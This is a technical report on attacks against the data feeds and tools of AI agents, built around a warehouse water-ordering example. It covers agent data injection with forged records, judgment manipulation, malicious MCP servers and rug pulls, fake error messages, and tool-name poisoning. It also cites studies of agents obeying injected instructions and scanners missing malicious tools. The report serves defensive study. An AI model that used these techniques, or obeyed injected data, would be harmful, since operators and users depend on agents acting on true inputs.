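# Data manipulation and denial of service against the inputs of AI agents

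## How an AI agent learns about the world

In this report, an AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly reads data, decides what to do, and acts through tools, which are programs it can call to fetch data or carry out tasks. Such a system can reorder stock, schedule work or manage equipment, all of which depend on outside data such as stock counts, delivery dates and weather forecasts. An attacker who controls a source of this data can feed the agent false values (data manipulation) or keep true ones from arriving in time (denial of service). The agent may then make a bad decision even though every part of it works as designed.

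An AI agent might order bottled water for a warehouse. Every morning it reads a count of the stock on the shelves and a weather forecast, since people drink more water in the heat. It works out how much to buy and sends the order to a supplier. A wrong count is enough to make it buy the wrong amount, so an attacker doesn't have to break into the agent itself.

### Perceiving, reasoning, acting

Engineers often divide an agent's work into three parts that repeat in a loop. *The agent function*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes these as perceiving, reasoning and acting. An agent perceives by gathering information (events, sensor inputs, signals from other programs) and updating its internal state. It reasons by analysing that state against its goals, and acts by selecting and carrying out a step towards them. The warehouse agent perceives by fetching the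 count and the forecast, reasons by settling on a quantity, and acts by placing the order. It repeats the loop the next morning with a new count.

An AI agent learns about the world through text that a program adds to a document, which a language model then reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The agent keeps a running record called the agent context. At first this holds only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets guidelines for the agent's behaviour. The agent appends the user's request and sends the whole context to the language model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If it returns a call, the agent runs the tool, the tool contacts an outside system, and the agent adds the response to the context. The model then reads the updated context and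 returns its next decision. This repeats until the model judges the task complete.

To fetch information, the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result "flows back into the conversation", according to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The number of bottles in the warehouse therefore reaches the model as a few characters of text, in the same stream as the developer's guidelines and the user's request.

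Choi and colleagues sort the contents of that stream into instructions, which are meant to steer the agent, and agent data, which is not. They compare the two to code and non-executable data in ordinary software. The comparison is imperfect because agent data still influences what the agent does by giving the model context for its decisions. The agent fetches the data for that purpose. An ordering agent, for example, has to base its orders on the stock count to be useful.

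### Tools, feeds and MCP

A tool result is what a tool returns. A feed is a source that the agent reads repeatedly for current values. The warehouse agent has two feeds, one for stock and one for weather. The tool is the program that answers the agent's call, while the feed behind it may draw on barcode scanners, a database, or a remote forecasting service, so a tool that works correctly can still return bad data from its feed.

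Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that other people run. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The owner of a data source puts a program called a server in front of it, and any agent that uses MCP can then call the tools on that server. When the project released a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits and published supporting statements from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

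The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has a weather tool as its running example, which is convenient here. The server offers a tool with the name "get_weather", a one-line description, and a note that it needs a city name or zip code. The agent's side sends that name with the argument "New York". Back comes a short piece of text giving a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy conditions, with an error flag set to false. The example reply does not include the location of the thermometer or the time of the reading. (The protocol has an optional field for the time of last modification. A server can leave it out.)

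MCP allows some checking of results. A server may declare the form its results will take, such as a number for temperature, a string of text for conditions and a number for humidity. Its results must then fit that form, and the agent's side should check that they do. This check catches a temperature sent as a word or a reply with no humidity, but it cannot catch a wrong number, so a reading of 22.5 degrees passes even if the temperature outside is 38.

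The error flag has a similar weakness, because the server sets it. When a call fails, for example because the service behind the tool is down, the server should return a result with the flag set to true, and the agent's side should pass this on to the model so that it can try again. But if the server has lost half its data and returns the other half with the flag set to false, the reply looks like any other. The example replies also carry a field with the value "complete". The alternative value in the specification is "input_required", for a server that needs something more from the caller, so "complete" describes the state of the call and doesn't show whether the data is whole.

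### Records and the world

Checking a record against the thing it describes was difficult long before language models existed. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (David Clark and David Wilson, 1987) distinguishes internal consistency, where records agree with one another, from external consistency, where they agree with the real world. A computer can test internal consistency by checking that the books balance, but it cannot directly test external consistency because it normally has no sensors to observe the world.

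Clark and Wilson use stock as an example. If one employee can authorise a purchase, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and approve the payment, that employee can pay a fictitious company for goods that never come. The books balance, but there is an error "in the correspondence between real and recorded inventory". They recommend a practice that businesses used long before computers, which is to give each step to a different person, so that the records should match the goods unless those people conspire. The person who checks deliveries at the loading dock connects the records to the real stock.

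An agent is in the same position as Clark and Wilson's computer. The water agent cannot walk down the aisle. It can call a second tool, but that returns another record, such as a sales log or another service's forecast. Comparing records is still useful because a contradiction is good evidence that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the records are correct, and weaker still if both draw on the same source. Giving the agent its own camera or thermometer would help, but the readings would still reach the model as tool results, and an attacker could target the device instead.

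Forecasts are harder to check than counts. Another chapter of the NIST volume, using weather as its example, says it is difficult to talk about the integrity of a prediction until the time has passed and someone can compare it with what happened. A person can check a stock count this afternoon but has to wait until Friday to check Friday's forecast. If deliveries take four days, water ordered then won't arrive until Tuesday.

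### Integrity and availability

Security engineers usually list confidentiality, integrity and availability as the three goals of protecting information. An agent mainly needs integrity and availability from its data. Confidentiality matters little here because the attacker need not learn any secrets. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information", the same wording that heads NIST's *availability* entry.

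For an agent, integrity means that the data is true and unaltered, and availability means that it arrives when the agent needs it. Data manipulation attacks integrity, while denial of service against perception attacks availability.

The phrase "true and unaltered" covers two properties, which Shirey (2007) defines separately in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*. "Data integrity" means that nobody has changed, destroyed or lost the data without authority. "Correctness integrity" means that the information in the data is accurate and consistent, though Shirey warns that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined. Suppose the true count is 174, and an intruder on the network changes it to 274 on its way to the agent. Data integrity has failed, and a digital signature on the original message would expose the change. Now suppose the attacker controls the stock system itself and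 enters 274 there. Every later copy matches the original and every signature is valid, so data integrity is intact even though the number is false.

Shirey's definition of denial of service covers delay as well as prevention. If the warehouse agent must order at 8 a.m. and an attacker delays the forecast until noon, that is a denial of service even though the forecast arrives in full.

Omission is hard to classify as either data manipulation or denial of service. If an attacker removes half the rows from a stock report, the loss violates data integrity as Shirey defines it, and the agent also lacks data that it needed. It makes sense to class this as denial of service, because the attacker has withheld true data and added nothing false. But if the shortened report looks complete (a partial result), the agent will add up the remaining rows and get a false total, much as if someone had forged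 the number.

AWS and Google both treat perception as a point of attack in their security guidance for agents. AWS calls the perception layer a "high-value target" because it forms the agent's worldview, and lists two main threats: subtle changes to inputs that bias the agent's reasoning, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data for the model to obey. Google's *Focus on Agents* includes sensor readings, application state and recently opened documents among an agent's inputs. It calls their handoff to the reasoning core "a critical security juncture" because the agent must distinguish its user's commands from untrusted data. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains that this is hard because the model works from a single prompt that combines instructions with outside data, and current language models do not rigorously separate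 the parts.

That is a real problem, but solving it would not stop an agent from acting on a false stock count. An agent that separated data from commands perfectly would still treat the count as data and order accordingly. AWS's first threat does cover this case, but its list of perception threats omits data that never arrives. The nearest entry, flooding the agent with information, is listed under reasoning. AWS also holds that perception can rely largely on conventional security controls. That seems right for tampering in transit, but it looks optimistic for data that is wrong at its source, for the reason Clark and Wilson gave.

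### The warehouse in numbers

Suppose customers take an average of 100 units of water a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and each day's demand is independent of the day before. The agent orders every morning, and each order arrives four mornings later. It follows a standard inventory management rule and orders enough to bring stock on hand plus stock on order up to a target, called the order-up-to level.

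The target has to cover five days of demand, which is one more than the delivery time. Monday's order arrives on Friday morning, and Tuesday's order not until Saturday morning. So whatever is on the shelves or on its way once the agent has placed Monday's order must last from Monday through Friday, and nothing the agent orders later can help. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, gives the general formula, with $r$ for the time between orders, $L$ for the delivery time, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, and $z$ for the safety factor:

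$$S = (r+L)\mu + z\sigma\sqrt{r+L}$$

Here $r$ is 1 and $L$ is 4. Mean demand over five days is 5 × 100 = 500. The spread grows more slowly than the mean because busy days and slack days partly cancel. The variances add up to 5 × 20² = 2,000, so the standard deviation is 20 × √5, or about 44.7. If demand follows a normal distribution, it has a 95% chance of staying below 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the target is 500 + 1.645 × 20 × √5, or about 574.

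At 95% cover, the warehouse runs short on about one day in twenty, or 18 days a year. Some businesses want far fewer shortages. A pacemaker distributor in *Service Levels and Lead Times in Supply Chains*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, aims for 99.9%. That level corresponds to a safety factor of 3.08 and would raise the water target to about 638. In both cases the extra stock covers chance variation in demand, but the formula has no term for an error in the stock count.

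On a normal morning, after the day's delivery, 174 units are on hand and 300 are in transit, 100 from each of the three previous mornings' orders. The total is 474, so the agent orders 100 to get back to 574. Customers take about 100 units during the day, leaving 74, and the next delivery brings the stock back up to 174. If customers take 130 instead, the next morning's count is 144 and the agent orders 130. Each order under this rule equals the previous period's demand, as noted in the Seoul slides.

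A spreadsheet could do this arithmetic. The language model handles the less regular parts of the job, such as using a heatwave forecast to raise the coming week's estimate above 100 units a day, which raises the target. The figure of 300 units in transit comes from the agent's own record of its orders, but the stock count of 174 and the forecast come from outside, through tools. Each unit by which the stock count is too high reduces the order by one, until the order reaches zero.

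## False data and hidden instructions

On a normal morning the water agent has 174 units on hand and 300 in transit, so it orders 100 to reach its target of 574. An attacker who wants it to order nothing could use the stock feed in at least three ways. The missing order looks the same each time, but the agent fails differently inside, so different defences help.

Suppose each row of the feed holds a count from the stock system and a free-text note that delivery drivers can fill in.

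In an instruction injection, the attacker leaves the correct count of 174 unchanged and adds a note telling the agent to skip today's water order. The note is only data, but the model follows it as if the user or the developer had written it.

In an agent data injection, the attacker writes the note, which contains no command, to look like another row of the feed, listing 100 more units of water in a back room. The model treats the row as output from the stock system and adds 100 to 174. With the 300 in transit, the total is already 574.

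The attacker can also change the count itself to 274, in the stock system or in whatever supplies it. Now the model takes the number for a count of bottled water from the stock system, and that's exactly what it is. It adds 300, gets 574 and orders nothing. The model has misread nothing, and the number is false. (The forged row and the altered count are both data manipulation, since a false value reaches the agent either way.)

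One way to tell these attacks apart is to replace the language model with a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet would ignore a command in a notes column and treat a forged row as text in the cell where the driver typed it, so in both cases it would order 100 units as usual. Given a count of 274, it would order nothing, as the model does.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which presents a benchmark for data-analysis agents, gives an example of an altered value. An agent asks which store earned the most, and the tool correctly returns Store B with $450,000. A program between the tool and the agent swaps the labels, so the agent receives Store A with $450,000 and no warning. The source table is unchanged, and the false answer looks plausible.

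### Forged data from honest tools

Choi and colleagues coined the term "agent data injection". They write $I$ for the instructions that reach a model and split the agent data into a trusted part, $D_T$, and an untrusted part, $D_U$. The tool or the agent generates trusted data by its own internal logic, as when an email service fills in the sender field. Untrusted data is whatever an outsider can write, such as the email's subject and body. In the stock feed, the count would be trusted and the driver's note untrusted.

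The attacker adds some text, $D_A$, to the untrusted data. If an instruction injection succeeds, the model produces almost the same output as if that text had been part of its instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A,\,(D_T,\;D_U))$$

If an agent data injection succeeds, the output is almost what it would have been had the text been part of the trusted data:

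$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I,\,(D_T \Vert D_A,\;D_U))$$

The two formulas have the same left-hand side because the attacker writes in the same place in both attacks. They differ only in where the model puts the text. Neither describes the altered count. In the same notation, that would be $\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T', D_U))$, where $D_T'$ is trusted data containing a false value, and the model puts everything where it belongs. Choi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agents, tools and outside services are honest and work correctly, and that the attacker can only post content such as reviews, comments and emails. A malicious tool server would break the first assumption.

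The forgery imitates delimiters, the characters that mark where one field or record in structured data stops and the next begins. JSON, a common text format, uses quotation marks and braces. An ordinary program applies exact rules, so it can tell a real delimiter from a quotation mark that somebody typed in a comment. A language model goes by what looks likely, so it may take an imitation for a real boundary even when the tool has marked the character as plain text. The imitation doesn't have to be close, since various wrong delimiters worked in 35.8% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Forging a complete record mattered more than matching the delimiters. Across the models tested, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that formed no valid record.

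Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar holds. On JSON data, the attack succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model. On web page data, where a forged button reused the label of a real one, it succeeded 33.3% to 100% of the time. Without an attack, the same models answered more than 80% of the JSON questions correctly. All six models date from 2025, and current ones may perform differently.

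The attack also worked on three products, Claude in Chrome and two other browser agents. A forged entry in a product review could lead an agent to press "Buy Now" when it was trying to open more reviews. The attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

To test defences, Choi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model. They ran 935 instruction injections and 108 agent data injections. The instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, and only 0.2% of the time with no added defence at all. Agent data injection did far better:

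| Defence added to the agent | Success of agent data injection |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for commands in incoming data | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks actions against the user's task | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Rules restricting tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
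| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% |

The filter caught 326 of the instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contained no commands. The second model flagged 14 of the 108 but identified the injected data as the cause in only one. It had little evidence of an attack because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. Most of the attacks that still worked against the random codes added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a list to be totaled. An extra row of bottled water would be an attack of this type.

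Strict tracking stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. That protection applies only to forgeries passed through honest tools. If the stock system itself holds a count of 274, the tracking label, like a valid signature, shows only where the number came from. Authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness", according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities.

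### Judgment manipulation

An attacker can also influence how the model weighs the numbers without changing them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this judgment manipulation. Its main example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper contains a sentence saying that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and the agent scores the paper too highly. The sentence contains no instruction, and it can work even if the agent correctly treats it as part of the paper. In the warehouse, a driver's note might say that the heatwave forecast is exaggerated. The forecast would be unchanged, but the agent might give it less weight.

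Qu and colleagues define the property that such an attack violates. Let $J(q,d)$ be the agent's decision for a request $q$ and data $d$, and let $\delta$ be something the attacker adds to the data. They call $\delta$ task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity then requires, for every task-irrelevant $\delta$,

$$J(q,\,d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\,d)$$

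Praise in a paper should not change the paper's score. An altered stock count, however, falls outside the definition of judgment integrity on its natural reading. If the count is changed from 174 to 274, a correct reasoner orders nothing instead of 100, so the change is relevant to the task and the formula does not require the order to stay the same. An agent could therefore have perfect judgment integrity and still act on every false count it received.

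The property is hard to enforce even for empty praise. A system can separate commands from untrusted text, but not judgment, because the text "is the evidence on which the judgment depends". Qu and colleagues assessed eleven defence systems and concluded that five partly protect judgment and six don't protect it at all. The six include CaMeL, which they credit with fully protecting both instructions and data flow. They based these ratings on the systems' designs and ran no attacks.

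False data differs from training-data poisoning and adversarial perturbation. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, so the damage stays in the model whatever the feed contains later. A false count does not change the model and does harm only while the feed is wrong. Adversarial perturbation makes small, calculated changes to an input so that a model misperceives it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) altered the pixels of an advertising banner to steer a vision model's answer when an agent asked where to click, while keeping that answer plausible. A person looking at the same screen would probably not be misled, whereas a false stock count of 274 would mislead a person as much as the agent.

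### Why separating instructions from data doesn't stop false data

Much of the work on securing agents tries to separate instructions from data. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to delete injected commands from data before the main model reads it. Average attack success across several benchmarks fell from over 40% to about 2%, while the agents' usefulness fell by about 1%. To make training examples, they inserted the instruction from one task into the data of another and taught the filter to restore the original data. The filter thus learned to copy relevant data faithfully, and nothing in that training would lead it to remove a wrong number such as 274.

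A better filter wouldn't help. The argument applies to a perfect one:

1. Separation sorts text by role, which means deciding whether the agent may treat a passage as a command.
2. An ordering agent has to let the stock count affect its orders.
3. A false count can arrive as well-formed data, in the right field, from the expected source, with no command in it.
4. The same count can be true on one morning and false on another.

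A perfect separator therefore passes the false count along as data, and the agent orders accordingly.

The last premise needs the most scrutiny. Suppose that on Monday the shelves hold 274 units and the feed shows 274. On Tuesday the shelves hold 174, but an attacker has made the feed show 274. With 300 units in transit on both days, the right order is zero on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. But the agent receives the same characters on both mornings, so it has no basis for ordering differently, and neither would a more intelligent model. Other information that differs between the two mornings, such as a sales log or a second count, would help. An agent with a sales log might well notice the discrepancy, but it would do so by comparing two records, not by separating instructions from data.

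*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly concludes that separation alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because adversarial data may still enter a tool's arguments when the agent follows no outside instruction. For the water agent, that argument is the order quantity. The paper also expresses doubt that separation by the model itself will ever hold against persistent attackers, so a perfect separator is an optimistic assumption.

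Nobody meant separation to check facts, but it still limits what a false value can lead to. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that commit to a list of tool calls before they read any outside data. A water agent built this way would read the count, read the forecast and order water from its usual supplier. Nothing in the feed could make it pay a stranger or email the price list to a competitor. Under a stricter design, isolated models each look at one file and report only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than get classified as an invoice, which the attacker could have achieved by submitting a real one.

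*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formalizes such designs, with computer-checked proofs. If the planning model never sees untrusted content and a separate model answers questions about that content, an injection can only corrupt the answers.

An attacker who controls the stock feed, though, can succeed just by corrupting the agent's answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that a fixed plan determines which tools the agent will call but leaves the parameters open to influence. Isolation stops an attacker from issuing commands, but falsifying a number doesn't require any.

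Dongol also proves a stronger result about leaks of the user's data. It requires that, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the system withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Dongol notes that an agent could then no longer reply to an email after reading it. The same rule would stop the water agent from ordering at all, because it has to place its order after reading the feed.

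Foerster and colleagues experimented with fixed plans for agents that operate a computer screen. In their system, a planner writes the whole plan before anything appears on the screen, with branches for the situations that might arise. A second model looks at the screen, and its observations determine which branch the system follows. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can use a false observation to send the system down the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The water agent's plan might have one branch that orders the shortfall if stock is below target and another that orders nothing. A false count of 274 would make the agent order nothing without any change to the plan.

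In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with 74 attacks. Of these, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 (87.8%) against one with a fixed, trusted plan. A fixed plan therefore helps little once the attacker works through branches that the plan already contains. The researchers designed the benchmark around this weakness, so the figures don't measure how often a fixed plan fails against attackers in general.

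Zingrillo and colleagues then limited what each branch may do, including which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. None of the 199 attacks in their full set succeeded, and the limits wrongly blocked four of 138 clean runs. That is a strong result, but as they point out, a request can meet these limits even if the condition for taking the branch was false. An order of zero, for example, is within any maximum order size. A minimum order would catch it, but would also mean buying water on mornings when the shelves really are full. When authorisation depends on a fact that only an untrusted source can supply, their planner is meant to prompt the user before it starts. In the warehouse, a person would then have to confirm the count every morning.

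The objection is therefore a good reason to use separation, since separation rules out many harmful actions. It does not rule out ordering water, because that is the agent's job.

### Hard cases

A feed can also mislead an agent when every figure in it is true. Suppose the agent estimates demand from a sales history, and an attacker removes some of the busiest days. If the estimate drops from 100 units a day to 80 and the spread stays the same, the order-up-to level falls from 574 to 474. The agent already has 474 units on hand and in transit, so it orders nothing. This is denial of service by omission. If the history carries a label such as "all sales, last 30 days", the label is now false, and the attack is also data manipulation. Checking each figure against the original receipts would reveal no error, so someone would have to notice that days were missing.

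Wording can also mislead agents. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five agents pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were phrased. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were hedged with phrases such as "results suggest", and 6.8% when the same claims were phrased confidently. An attacker could therefore hedge a true warning to make agents more likely to reject it, without stating anything false. That would be judgment manipulation, provided the hedge carries no real information about the evidence. Hedging made no difference to GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it raised the error rate of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by 20 percentage points. These models are all from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

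An honest mistake can produce the same false count as an attack. If a tired worker scans a pallet of 100 units twice, the feed shows 274 and the agent orders nothing. The agent is in the same position as on the Tuesday above, and a recount would expose the error in either case. Deliberate errors can follow a different pattern over time, however. Some honest mistakes make the count too high, others make it too low, and a few are absurd enough to stand out. An attacker can pick a believable number, wait for the week before a heatwave, and falsify the count again the next day. So a check that catches most honest mistakes may catch few deliberate errors.

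An outdated count was correct when it was made. Suppose someone counts 174 units at 6 a.m. and a large customer collects 100 of them at 7. The record "174 at 6 a.m." is still true, so the mistake is the agent's if it treats 174 as the stock at 8 a.m. If the reply leaves out the time, as MCP allows, the agent can't tell how old the count is. An attacker who withholds the newer count is denying service, while one who stamps the old count with the current time has made a false record. In each case the agent orders 100 units when it should order 200.

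## How tools and data sources are compromised

Before a language model reads a count of bottled water, a worker scans the pallets, the stock system stores the total, a tool fetches it over a network, and the agent's own software adds it to the context and may save it to memory. A weather forecast similarly passes from instruments through a forecasting company. An attacker can change or withhold the data at any of these points, but the access required and the chance that a person will notice vary from point to point.

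### From the shelf to the model

To tamper with stock counts at the shelf, an attacker has to be in the building or have help from someone who is. They can scan a pallet twice, or unplug the scanner so that no new counts arrive. Similarly, an attacker can distort a weather forecast by warming an outdoor thermometer. Each of these attacks affects only what one device measures, but because a false reading comes from the genuine device, it passes every later check on format or signature.

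An attacker with a login to the stock system can alter the record of any item, change the time of a count or delete rows without going near the warehouse. The altered records look ordinary to the agent, but everyone else who uses the system sees them too, and a manager who knows the shelves are half empty could notice the discrepancy.

An attacker who wants to falsify a commercial forecast at its source must break into the forecasting company or recruit an insider, and every customer may then get the same wrong forecast. If the source accepts contributions from the public, as a wiki or forum does, the attacker needs only an account. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on the data and tools that agents pick up as they run, calls this attacker a "man-in-the-environment". The attacker changes the material that the agent looks for without tampering with the agent's connections.

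Encryption and signatures make it hard to alter data in transit, but an attacker on the network can still delay or drop traffic they can't read. The agent then gets an error or waits a long time for a response. If there is a cache between the agent and the source, the agent may instead get an old copy of the data, such as yesterday's forecast, with no sign that it is out of date.

An attacker who controls the tool server can return any value, even if only for one customer on one morning. The stock system and the manager's screen still show 174, while the agent receives 274. Comparing the two numbers would reveal the discrepancy immediately, but people rarely look at what a tool returns to an agent.

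The last point of attack is the machine that runs the agent, which often stores the agent's list of tools and its memory. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool installed on this machine inherits the agent's access to files, including those that store its memory. A compromised weather tool could therefore alter the agent's saved sales history even if the stock tool has not been compromised.

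### Malicious tool servers

A tool is compromised when an attacker controls all or part of its code, server or data source. An attacker can gain this control without breaking into anything, by writing a tool, publishing it and waiting for people to install it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) studies this case, under the assumption that the attacker controls a server's code and documentation and everyone else involved is honest. More than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, most of them written by volunteers and small developers.

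Zhao and colleagues divide a server into six parts, including its configuration, start-up code and tools, and derive twelve categories of attack from them. Three categories cover what a server returns. One concerns the prompt templates it offers to users, and the other two directly concern an agent's data. In a tool output attack, the tool's result may contain disinformation, a phishing link, instructions for the model, private data for the model to pass on, or so much text that it overloads the agent's software. The paper's example of disinformation is an investment tool that gives accurate analyses until one day it urges the user to buy a particular stock.

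A resource output attack abuses "resources", which are documents or records that a server offers for reading. A malicious server can fetch the requested data, then omit or alter parts of it. It can also make old data look current by giving the resource a recent modification date, because the protocol doesn't check the date against the data. So the optional timestamp that might help the water agent spot an old count is only as reliable as the server that supplies it.

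To test feasibility, Zhao and colleagues built one malicious server for each category. They tested the tool-output server against ten pairings of a model with a host, the application that runs the agent. All 15 attempts on each pairing succeeded. The paper doesn't say which of the five kinds of output the server returned. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to hosts that add tool results to the context unfiltered and to models that pass the content on to users. The 100% success rate therefore shows that neither the host nor the model blocked the output, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would place a wrong order because of a false count.

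Inspecting a server before installing it gives limited protection. Most hosts start every registered server automatically, and they may be configured to fetch the newest version each time. An owner can therefore approve harmless code and later unknowingly run something different, which security researchers call a rug pull.

Automatic scanners did poorly too. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from interchangeable parts, made ten for each category, and gave all 120 to two scanners. The first, mcp-scan, flagged four. It also has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the examination. The second, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to read the code. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten with malicious tool output. Unlike a command that opens a back door, a misleading sentence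 or number often doesn't look suspicious in the code.

### Tools that corrupt or delay data

Hu and colleagues list thirteen things a malicious tool can do once an agent calls it. Five steal or misuse private data. Four attack integrity by inserting false records into the agent's memory or knowledge base, deleting records, deleting files, or downloading the attacker's programs. The other four attack availability by monopolising the processor, monopolising the graphics processor, stalling the reply, or encrypting the agent's files. In the warehouse, false sales records could lower the demand estimate, and a stalled forecast could arrive too late for the 8 a.m. order.

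Researchers asked a language model to write each tool, then ran it in a controlled environment. A checking program accepted a tool only if it had the intended effect, such as adding a record to a test database or taking more than 60 seconds to reply. The program also rejected tools too similar in structure to earlier ones, and its feedback went into the next attempt. This produced 100 working tools for each behaviour. Models with their safety training intact, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote such tools, for one to three cents each.

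Hu and colleagues then hid the malicious code inside 5,727 real tools collected from public directories. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them still did their advertised job while carrying out the hidden behaviour. An owner who finds that a tool works has therefore learned little about whether it is safe.

The table gives results for the hidden code that bears most directly on an agent's data. Bandit is a general checker for risky code patterns, while the other two scanners are made for agent tools. The last row combines the paper's figures for 1,147 code repositories of ordinary tools.

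| | Bandit | AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco MCP Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: inserting false records | 3.4% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Missed: deleting database records | 16.3% | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Missed: deleting files | 14.3% | 61.0% | 54.9% |
| Missed: stalling the reply | 5.9% | 63.0% | 95.0% |
| Missed: encrypting files | 31.4% | 73.2% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary repositories wrongly flagged | 63% | 38% | 0.6% |

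Bandit flags far more malicious tools than the other scanners, partly because it flags most tools. Cisco's scanner almost never raises a false alarm, but it missed every tool that inserted false records.

Scanners would probably do worse at detecting a tool that simply returns a wrong value, which is not among the thirteen behaviours in the study. Each of those behaviours leaves a trace that the checking program could look for, such as a changed file or a busy processor. A stock tool that adds 100 to the count leaves no such trace. Tools often do legitimate arithmetic, such as converting cases into bottles, so a scanner would need the correct answer to detect the error. If the tool runs on the attacker's own server, this kind of scanner also has no access to its code.

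### False errors

A compromised tool can also pretend to have failed. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models as one of twelve types of attack. The tool returns an error message saying that the agent must follow certain instructions to get its result. These are unrelated to the task, such as shutting down a running program. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the instructions.

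The attack succeeded 39.21% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by model. It was 1.31% for GPT-5, 65.90% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 85.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Real error messages often include instructions for what to do next, which may be why so many models complied. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

These figures measure how agents respond to an injected instruction, not to an outage, because the fake error is there to introduce the instruction. An attacker could deny the water agent its stock count by returning an error with no instruction in it, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

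In another of their attacks, which comes closer to corrupting a feed, the tool reports that it is no longer available and names a replacement that the attacker also controls. Zhang and colleagues counted the attack as successful when the agent called the replacement and gave it information the tool didn't need. The attack succeeded in 53.75% of attempts on average, and in 75% with GPT-5, even though that model almost never obeyed a fake error. Services do get replaced, and the agent is still trying to do what its user asked, so a redirection is much less suspicious than an order to shut something down. If the replacement were a stock tool, it could supply every count from that morning on.

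### Steering an agent to the wrong source

An agent chooses tools from a list of names and descriptions, and it normally can't see the code behind them. An attacker who changes the list can therefore redirect the agent without touching the genuine feed. Sometimes the attacker only needs to write an enticing description. When Zhao and colleagues offered five models a malicious resource described this way, the models chose it 66.7% of the time on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it every time. o3 chose it in only 13.3% of trials and usually chose no resource at all, citing doubts about authenticity.

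The list of tools can also change while the agent is working. WebMCP is a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Pages often load scripts from other companies, for purposes such as advertising, and those scripts can add tools too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a script adds a malicious tool under the name of a genuine one. The tests used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

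When the malicious tool claimed the name first, the agents called it and sent it their data in every run. When it displaced a genuine tool that was already on the list, they did so in 94%. A more capable model is not much help here, because the agent picks the right name and the name leads to the wrong tool. Timing did matter. In a separate test, the swap always worked if it came before the agent started and never worked once the agent had read the list. (The main experiment reports successful swaps during a session, so the exact cut-off is unclear.)

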